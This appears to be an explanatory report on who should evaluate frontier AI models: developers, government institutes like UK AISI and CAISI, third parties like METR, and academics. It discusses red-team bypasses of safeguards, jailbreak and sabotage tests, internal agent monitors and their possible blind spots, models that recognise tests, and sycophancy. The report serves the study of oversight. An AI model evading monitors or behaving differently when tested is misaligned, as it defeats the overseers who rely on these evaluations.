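# Who should test frontier AI models: dividing evaluation work among developers, government institutes and academic researchers

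## What does evaluating a frontier model involve, and who does it today?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at a year behind the state of the art, so the set keeps changing. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with hacking or with making a biological weapon, and for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to the user. Government institutes, a few specialised outside organisations and a large, scattered population of academics also test them. These groups differ a good deal in what they can see of a model, how long they have with it and what they may publish, so it matters who does which part of the testing.

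At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of questions, tasks or scenarios that researchers give a model, and an analysis of its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes what developers do with the results. If a model appears very capable at hacking or biology, they may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies or acts outside its assignment, they may disclose this or postpone the release. Developers often go through several rounds of testing and fixing before making a decision.

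Decision-oriented testing informs a particular decision, such as whether a developer should release a model or add a safeguard, or whether a regulator should enforce a rule. Foundational evaluation research studies the tests themselves, including whether they measure what their users think they measure, whether they give consistent results, whether they predict anything outside the laboratory, and how to build better ones. The same person can do both, but the two kinds of work address different questions and differ in how good an answer must be to be useful.

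### One cyber test, two questions

In a hypothetical example, a developer builds a simulated company network, gives its new model control of one machine and asks it to reach a database on another. The developer's safety policy already requires extra safeguards before release if a model succeeds in at least half its attempts. The model succeeds in nine of 20 attempts, or 45%.

The decision question is whether the model has crossed the threshold. On the face of it, no. But 20 attempts are few. The standard error of the rate is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 23% to 67%. Eighty attempts at the same success rate would halve the error, and the interval would still include 50%. So the developer has to settle the matter by judgement, perhaps by adding the safeguards anyway. It can do that in days, and it needs an answer only good enough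 to act on. (Real thresholds are often less tidy than this one. As Brundage and colleagues note, the criteria for passing or failing an evaluation are often implicit.)

The research question is whether the score predicts success against a defended network. The simulated network has no defenders, while a real company may have monitoring software and staff who cut off a suspicious account within minutes. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need several models with different scores on the simulated network, a second set of networks with active defenders, and enough runs to see whether the models that do better on the first also do better on the second. If every model failed once a defender reacted, including those that scored 80%, the 50% threshold would not be a useful measure of the risk to well-defended companies, though it might still matter for the many companies that defend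 themselves badly. That finding would change how all the test's earlier scores should be interpreted, but it would arrive months after the developer had to make its release decision, using a threshold whose meaning depends on this research.

### The steps, and who can hold them

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes a possible harm, who might cause it and what help from an AI model would make a difference. Evaluations in which developers give outsiders non-public information have mostly concerned biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks and deception, according to Brundage and colleagues. They add that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish substantive threat models. Readers of the results therefore often can't tell whether the test fits the risk.

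Then somebody builds the test, which includes the tasks, the environment and the scoring rule. A different organisation can run it. Scale AI, a private company, built a chemistry benchmark named DualChem through a partnership with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in documents of October 2026). The benchmark is meant to help government agencies determine the risk of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government can also build tests. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Exclusive data is useful because a model can't have memorised answers that were never public.

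The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and computing power to get the best performance a model can give. A model that gets one try and no tools may fail at a task that it would solve with a command line and fifty tries. A low score can therefore result from weak elicitation as well as a weak model, and the worst result that evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) advised in a July 2026 briefing that any estimate of cyber risk be read alongside the compute budget behind it. If safeguards make a model refuse to hack, the test can't measure its hacking skill, so developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed,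 according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

Brundage and colleagues list problems that outsiders face when running tests: very low limits on how many queries they may send, software faults that appear only after hours of running, providers that switch to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone, and updates during an evaluation that invalidate earlier results. Some tests depend more on human skill than on machinery. UK AISI's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the fault and report back.

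Interpreting a score means deciding what it implies about risk. Outsiders can take part in this step even if they didn't build or run the tests. For example, Anthropic writes risk reports on its own models, and METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI systems, publishes external reviews of particular sections, including those on automated research and misalignment (METR, *Updates*). The results are then published, usually in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the results were produced, though some outside evaluators publish their own reports in full.

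The last step is to check whether the test was valid. This moves the work from testing that informs decisions to foundational research, and release schedules don't require this check.

Different actors can carry out different steps of an evaluation, and responsibility for a step can pass from one actor to another. FAR.AI, a non-profit, built a test which showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which was arguing for a grant to FAR.AI and so is not a neutral source, but it is plausible that an outsider would notice a risk and the developer would then take over the routine measurement. Developers still control most of the steps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent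 Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

### Validity, reliability and depth of access

Evaluation validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test result. The same result can support one interpretation but not another. In the example above, the 45% result is decent evidence that the model can string several break-ins together on a quiet network, but poor evidence that it could rob a bank.

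A reliable test gives about the same result each time it is run on the same model. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in set-up, model version or even the timing of queries can change results substantially. A reliable test can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Reliability and validity are both harder to achieve with more complicated systems. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance, and she called the situation "a mess." Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. This weakens validity, because good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

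How thoroughly anyone can check such things depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and see outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or its written reasoning. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and activations (the values it computes while it works on an input). Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, but developers can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore list fine-tuning separately, under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data, internal documents and versions of the model that don't refuse requests. They found that in January 2026 most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

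METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one exception. For a report on the risk of AI agents operating outside their developers' control, METR worked with the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with non-public information about how the companies use them.

### The four groups, their size and their money

The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars (CNBC, 2026). Only some of those people test models, but these evaluation teams work alongside the people who trained the models and can use the same computers.

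Among government institutes, the British one is by far the best equipped. AISI's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing resources, which are national facilities that others also use. The American centre is far smaller. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement for 2026, of which $10 million went to CAISI, according to a letter to congressional appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI at almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. At recent exchange rates, £66 million is closer to eight or nine times $10 million, so CAISI may have some money from elsewhere, but UK AISI's funding is several times larger either way. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI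 in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports. For 2027, NIST (2026) has requested an extra $17 million for all its AI work, including CAISI. Despite its small size, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developers and the government. Most are specialised non-profits. Apollo Research works mainly on deception, and SecureBio on biological risk. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made a rough estimate from public information that these bodies and the government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working specifically on frontier AI, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months,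 which CNBC compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, though donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff that October. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, received $22.7 million from a single donor the same month, according to its *Funders* page. Some evaluators are companies. Vals AI, which builds industry-specific benchmarks and sells no frontier model of its own, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. Some grants are much smaller. Founders Pledge describes one of $500,000 for a team at FAR.AI and another of $200,000 for a six-month task force at Apart Research.

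Academics are harder to count, because few of them work on evaluation full time and no institution represents them. Brundage and colleagues regard universities as a large source of people who already have many of the technical skills needed for auditing. Funding comes in small amounts. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*; the largest possible grant is about 0.3% of the institute's yearly budget. In the United States, MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill with $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing and data that researchers and students in every branch of AI would share.

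### Five differences

Deciding who should do what takes more than comparing the groups' size and money. A well-funded evaluator can't answer the question about the defended network with four days and black-box access, and a professor with years to spare can't answer the question about the threshold while the model is still secret. Five differences between the groups affect how the work should be divided.

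Access to the model is the most basic requirement. Developers have full access and decide how much to grant others, including any structured access, which means controlled ways to study a model without receiving a copy. The available compute limits how thorough the elicitation can be and how many times a test can run. Before a release, outside evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and often have only days. Academics can take longer after the release because they have no launch deadline.

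Academics who study public models can usually publish what they find, while evaluators with privileged access work under confidential contracts. A government can also stop its own institute from publishing, as the US administration did with CAISI's model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer. Evaluators' independence depends on access as well as funding. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models and needs their goodwill to get access to future ones. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, will see more than METR usually does but will also depend more on the developer.

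## What can developers test that outsiders cannot, and how far can their results be trusted?

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Its staff can compare checkpoints, the copies they save at successive stages of training, to see roughly when a dangerous ability appeared. They can also test a helpful-only model, a version that never learned to refuse requests, whenever they like, while CAISI depends on developers to provide versions with reduced safeguards.

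Developers also have far more time to test models. METR found three recent unreleased models at Anthropic in autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic finished training one of them, codenamed Model 2, in July and still had not released it when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's own testers therefore had at least three months with the model, while outsiders usually get a few weeks at most.

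Developers also have records of what their models do in real work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring system checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. No simulated test produces this much evidence about how agents behave at work. But the low block rate could mean either that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses much of what they try. To find out, somebody would have to read a random sample of the actions the monitor let through, and only Anthropic can draw that sample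 or let someone else do so.

Developers can also search their training data for leaked test questions. If the data included a question and its answer, the model may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can only infer it from the model's output.

### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimates how much faster the company's models are improving than before. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic combines each model's benchmark scores into a single index, then divides the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its earlier rate. The card gave a ratio of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, got 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic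 had not released. METR's 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. But if a company's unreleased models are improving faster than its released ones, anyone who sees only the released ones will underestimate its progress.

The ratio bears on releases through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing the risks of more capable models. One threshold in the policy concerns "dramatic acceleration" of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed that threshold already, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but he promised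 a company report on the matter in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). So even when an outsider and the developer largely agree about the measurements, the developer decides how its own rules apply to them.

### The conflict of interest, choice by choice

A developer that finds its model too dangerous to release loses revenue. In November 2026 Anthropic was also preparing a share offering that could be the biggest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer also chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into elicitation, sets the threshold and writes the report. Each of these choices can bias the result even if no one falsifies any numbers.

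A writer could alarm or reassure readers by choosing among three figures that describe Anthropic in the same year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and individual productivity doesn't translate directly into company-wide progress.

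Outsiders can criticise a poor measure if the developer discloses it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey on how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and also found that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. But readers of a published report can't see the tests that staff ran and left out.

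A developer's incentive to elicit a model's full ability depends on the test. A high score on a coding benchmark helps to sell the model, so the developer has good reason to try hard. On a test of whether the model can help to make a weapon, a low score makes release easier, so the developer could benefit from a half-hearted attempt. Outsiders can check some results once a model is public. For example, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on a coding benchmark. Reproducing results guards against exaggerated scores, but it is less useful against weak elicitation, because the outsider has to do better than the developer did, which may take a lot of compute. If the developer used a helpful-only model, the outsider also needs access to that version.

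Anyone can read a published threshold and notice when the developer rewrites it, but it is much harder for outsiders to find out how staff settled a borderline case, because the arguments usually stay in internal documents.

Selective reporting is the hardest problem for outsiders to detect. METR had access to the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and to other internal data. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Someone who had read only the public version could not have established this.

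METR then faced a similar restriction on its own report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought they were right because the information was commercially sensitive and could increase the risks that worried METR. Either reason could plausibly explain the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it, so the public knows that evidence is missing but has to trust METR's reading of it.

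Developers sometimes invite criticism they could have avoided. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report alongside an internal review and a review by METR.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Developers also do foundational evaluation research, such as OpenAI's work on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, then writes a change. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released an improved version, SWE-bench Verified. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the final set kept 500.

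In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

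The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't. One problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had assorted faults. The reviewers examined only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500. That is still enough to spoil comparisons between the best models, because a model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, only three points above the record.

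OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning on one of them contained the approximate later version of the software that introduced a parameter the hidden tests needed. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models (a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

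Most of this audit required money more than privileged access. It took 32,000 attempts by o3 (64 on each of 500 problems) and at least 828 expert reviews (six for each of 138 problems). Academics who study benchmarks rarely have such budgets. However, the problems, their solutions and the three models were all public. The main inside evidence was GPT-5.2's reasoning. OpenAI could also have searched its own training data for the solutions, the most direct test of contamination in its models. The published audit relies instead on what the models could reproduce.

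OpenAI had an interest in the result, because a flawed benchmark is a welcome explanation for slow progress and the audit implicated two competitors in the contamination. But OpenAI had also helped to build SWE-bench Verified, and it exposed contamination in its own model. Readers can look up the examples, so it is easy to believe that the flaws exist, but the exact percentage depends more on the judgement of reviewers OpenAI hired.

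OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the 731, were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249, or 34.1%, to be broken. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

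These faults can push scores down or up, because overly strict tests reject good solutions and tests that check too little accept incomplete ones. The engineers thought the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test that checked too little. A model that passed all of those tasks but none of the other broken ones could score at most about 75%. The record is 80.3%, so a model must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered broken for other reasons, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirement or already knowing the solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had found some models copying solutions from the projects' change histories and had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. So an outside company without OpenAI's internal access found a serious problem with the benchmark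 before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The Center for AI Safety reproduced GPT-5.4's score on this same benchmark, but doing so couldn't reveal that almost a third of the tasks were faulty. Such faults matter beyond marketing, because OpenAI uses coding results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If overly strict tests reject working code, the company may underestimate a model's capabilities.

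### Anthropic's index of automated research

Outsiders could examine SWE-bench because its tasks were public, but they cannot examine the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic introduced the index in September 2026 to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, using a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

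Anthropic calculated the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. Their account is consistent with the index, but it comes from the same company.

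Telling level 3 from level 4 takes judgement, and small errors there would change the headline figure. Suppose that exactly 90% of the work is at level 3 or 4, and the rating model rates one in ten level-3 tasks as level 4 but makes no errors in the other direction. Claude would then actually lead about 19% of the work, not 26%. An error of that size wouldn't explain the whole rise since February, unless Anthropic had changed the rating model or its instructions in between. The records could also be skewed, since agents log nearly everything they do, while a conversation between two researchers may leave no trace.

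Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company believes other developers could calculate the index from their own data and have third parties validate it. Anthropic also plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. An evaluator with the original records could have several people rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare their ratings with Claude's. Until somebody does this, the 26% figure is a useful disclosure but weak evidence for any precise claim about how far automation has gone.

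### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A competitor has the expertise to test a frontier model and no reason to make it look good. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. These tests check for unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users or helping them to do harm. Each company used the programming interface available to customers and relaxed some external safety filters for the other. They published their results on 27 August.

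*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated auditor, built on a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4, played the user and made up the setting in long simulated conversations. Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model it was scoring. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

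Anthropic found no extreme misalignment in any model. On most of the tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help when asked about drugs, bombs or terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

In its half of the testing, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of how often models invent facts. They also scored worse than o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's staff then read many of the transcripts and attributed most of the jailbreak gap to errors by the automatic grader. Without that check, OpenAI would have published an unfairly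 poor result for its competitor.

Some of the good results that each company got for the other's models are weaker evidence than they look. To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused difficult prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. OpenAI expected Claude to do well on these prompts because Claude may have different weaknesses. Likewise, Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems.

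Unfamiliarity with the other company's models also weakened the elicitation. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required the models' private reasoning, and its text-based system for operating tools suited Claude better. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. A test of covert sabotage used each company's built-in support for tools instead, and Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own infrastructure, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Neither company claimed to offer a precise comparison.

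The exercise is an incomplete substitute for outside scrutiny because it did not cover unreleased models, internal records or safety thresholds, where the conflict of interest is worst. No release depended on it, since the models tested were already public and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. Both companies had to consent, they exchanged findings before publication, and either could decline to take part again. They also share an interest in showing that the industry can police itself.

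Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organisation and require expertise with unfamiliar models. They think that releasing the test materials openly, as Anthropic has been doing with its sabotage and blackmail tests, scales better. Other researchers can then run the tests without waiting for two companies to agree, although they may run into the safety filters that OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed for each other.

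## What do government institutes add, and what limits them?

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in their exchange, a government institute can run the same test on unreleased models from several developers, and it has no model of its own to sell. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with five companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the newest three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue on renegotiated terms. CAISI can also test models that anyone can download, without needing permission. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cites an evaluation CAISI published in May 2026 of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-source model.

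Running the same test on every model doesn't by itself make the scores comparable. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI went partly wrong because Anthropic's software suited Claude better. An institute has no favourite, but it must still decide how much effort to put into eliciting each model's best performance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute published before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes this problem. If evaluators give every model the same prompts and tools, a model that needs unusual ones will score too low. If they tailor the set-up to each model, the scores will partly reflect how well the evaluators understood each model.

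### Classified information

Governments also know things about attackers that companies and academics don't. The AI Security Institute argued that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about who might cause harm and how. Suppose an intelligence service knows that a criminal group can break into hospital networks but can't write software that spreads from one machine to the next. An AI model's ability to help with that step would matter far more than its average score on hacking tasks. An evaluator without a security clearance would have to guess which step was holding the group back.

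CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings. According to NIST, experts from across government give feedback on the evaluations, and may take part in them, through the TRAINS Taskforce. Specialists in one agency can therefore check a test that another agency wrote. But nobody without a clearance can check whether the secret information supports the conclusion. If an institute said a model was dangerous because of something it couldn't disclose, academics couldn't judge whether its threat model was sound.

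Holding so much sensitive material also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. UK AISI tried to limit this risk by dividing its staff into groups that saw only what they needed and giving each company and testing exercise a code name.

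### How UK AISI tests models

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls the American institute a bit player in current debates and Britain's far larger and more powerful. UK AISI is larger, but its power is informal because no British law obliges developers to hand over their models. It gets access by agreement.

In the early post, the institute's staff wanted those agreements to include a helpful-only version of each model as well as the version planned for release, the ability to switch safeguards off, and fine-tuning. They also wanted regular technical discussions with the people at the company who knew the model best, covering the company's own test results so that they could calibrate theirs. Like METR, the institute depends on developers' goodwill. A developer could grant access to the model and still weaken the evaluation by answering questions slowly.

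At that time UK AISI tested for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, for effects on people such as manipulation, for the ability to act without human oversight, and for weaknesses in safeguards. It used several methods because each has a different fault:

- Automated question sets are quick and cover many topics. Another AI model grades the answers, using a marking guide by experts, and staff calibrate its grades against human ones. But answering questions differs from how people really use a model, so the institute warned against drawing strong claims from these tests alone.
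- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden string of text (a "flag") on a target computer. The score is easy to automate, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.
- Expert red teaming puts a specialist in front of the model for long, open-ended sessions. It gives more insight, but staff usually tested each scenario only once, so they couldn't tell how much the result would vary.
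- Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. They come closest to measuring whether a model makes an attacker more capable, and they take the longest.

UK AISI had published the results of tests on four language models from major companies, but it did not want to reveal its full methods, even to the developers. It also sought guarantees that they would not log its queries, because a company that keeps the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident. This kind of contamination spoiled SWE-bench Verified. But the secrecy makes it hard for a developer who disputes a result to find out how the institute reached it. UK AISI's staff recognised this and said they still had to work out how much to share.

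The early post also said the science was too immature to certify with confidence that a system is safe, but that independent tests could still verify companies' claims and push the companies to improve. UK AISI's July 2026 advice about compute budgets is consistent with that caution. If a score rises with the compute budget, it can't certify that a system is safe against an attacker who uses more compute than the tester did.

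UK AISI also works on evaluation methods. It built Inspect, an open-source framework for writing and running evaluations, which supplies the prompts, conversation handling, tools for agents and automatic grading. If the code for an Inspect test is public, researchers can rerun it on other models they have access to without rebuilding these parts, which makes it easier to check whether a result is reliable. The institute also funds outside research through its Challenge Fund.

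### The American order and its unpublished framework

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead the work. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is one of several bodies they must consult.

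Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The partners may get the model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period imprecisely as 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the terms of the order, which explicitly rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or approval. The benchmark covers only hacking, and the order contains nothing comparable for biological weapons or for models that deceive their users.

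The administration finalised the tests by 3 August, two days after the deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who announced this did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. In September the framework was still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government had to release the results of a review or even say that one had taken place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still called for public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

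There is a good reason to keep some of this secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. But that reason applies much more to the test tasks than to the list of models the government has tested. Hickok objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and that academics and smaller companies can't learn where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The order does let agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials may choose to show some outsiders more. Everyone else can't tell whether the government tested a model and found it acceptable or never saw it.

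A simpler weakness of the voluntary design, the Congressional Research Service points out, is that a major developer can decline to take part. CAISI's earlier agreements also left out some frontier companies. But the administration doesn't always rely on consent. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company may therefore agree to a voluntary test partly because it fears what the government could do if it refused.

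### Political control of CAISI

Within about a week of the order, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who added that CAISI was still testing models internally. Officials also had CAISI take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Five months later, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why. The original sources were anonymous, but there is little doubt that the assessments stopped appearing.

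The motive is harder to establish. Some of the Wall Street Journal's sources saw the halt as part of a struggle within the administration, in which National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others in the administration thought the order told a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Both explanations could be true even if officials were sincerely worried about national security and nobody disliked a particular finding.

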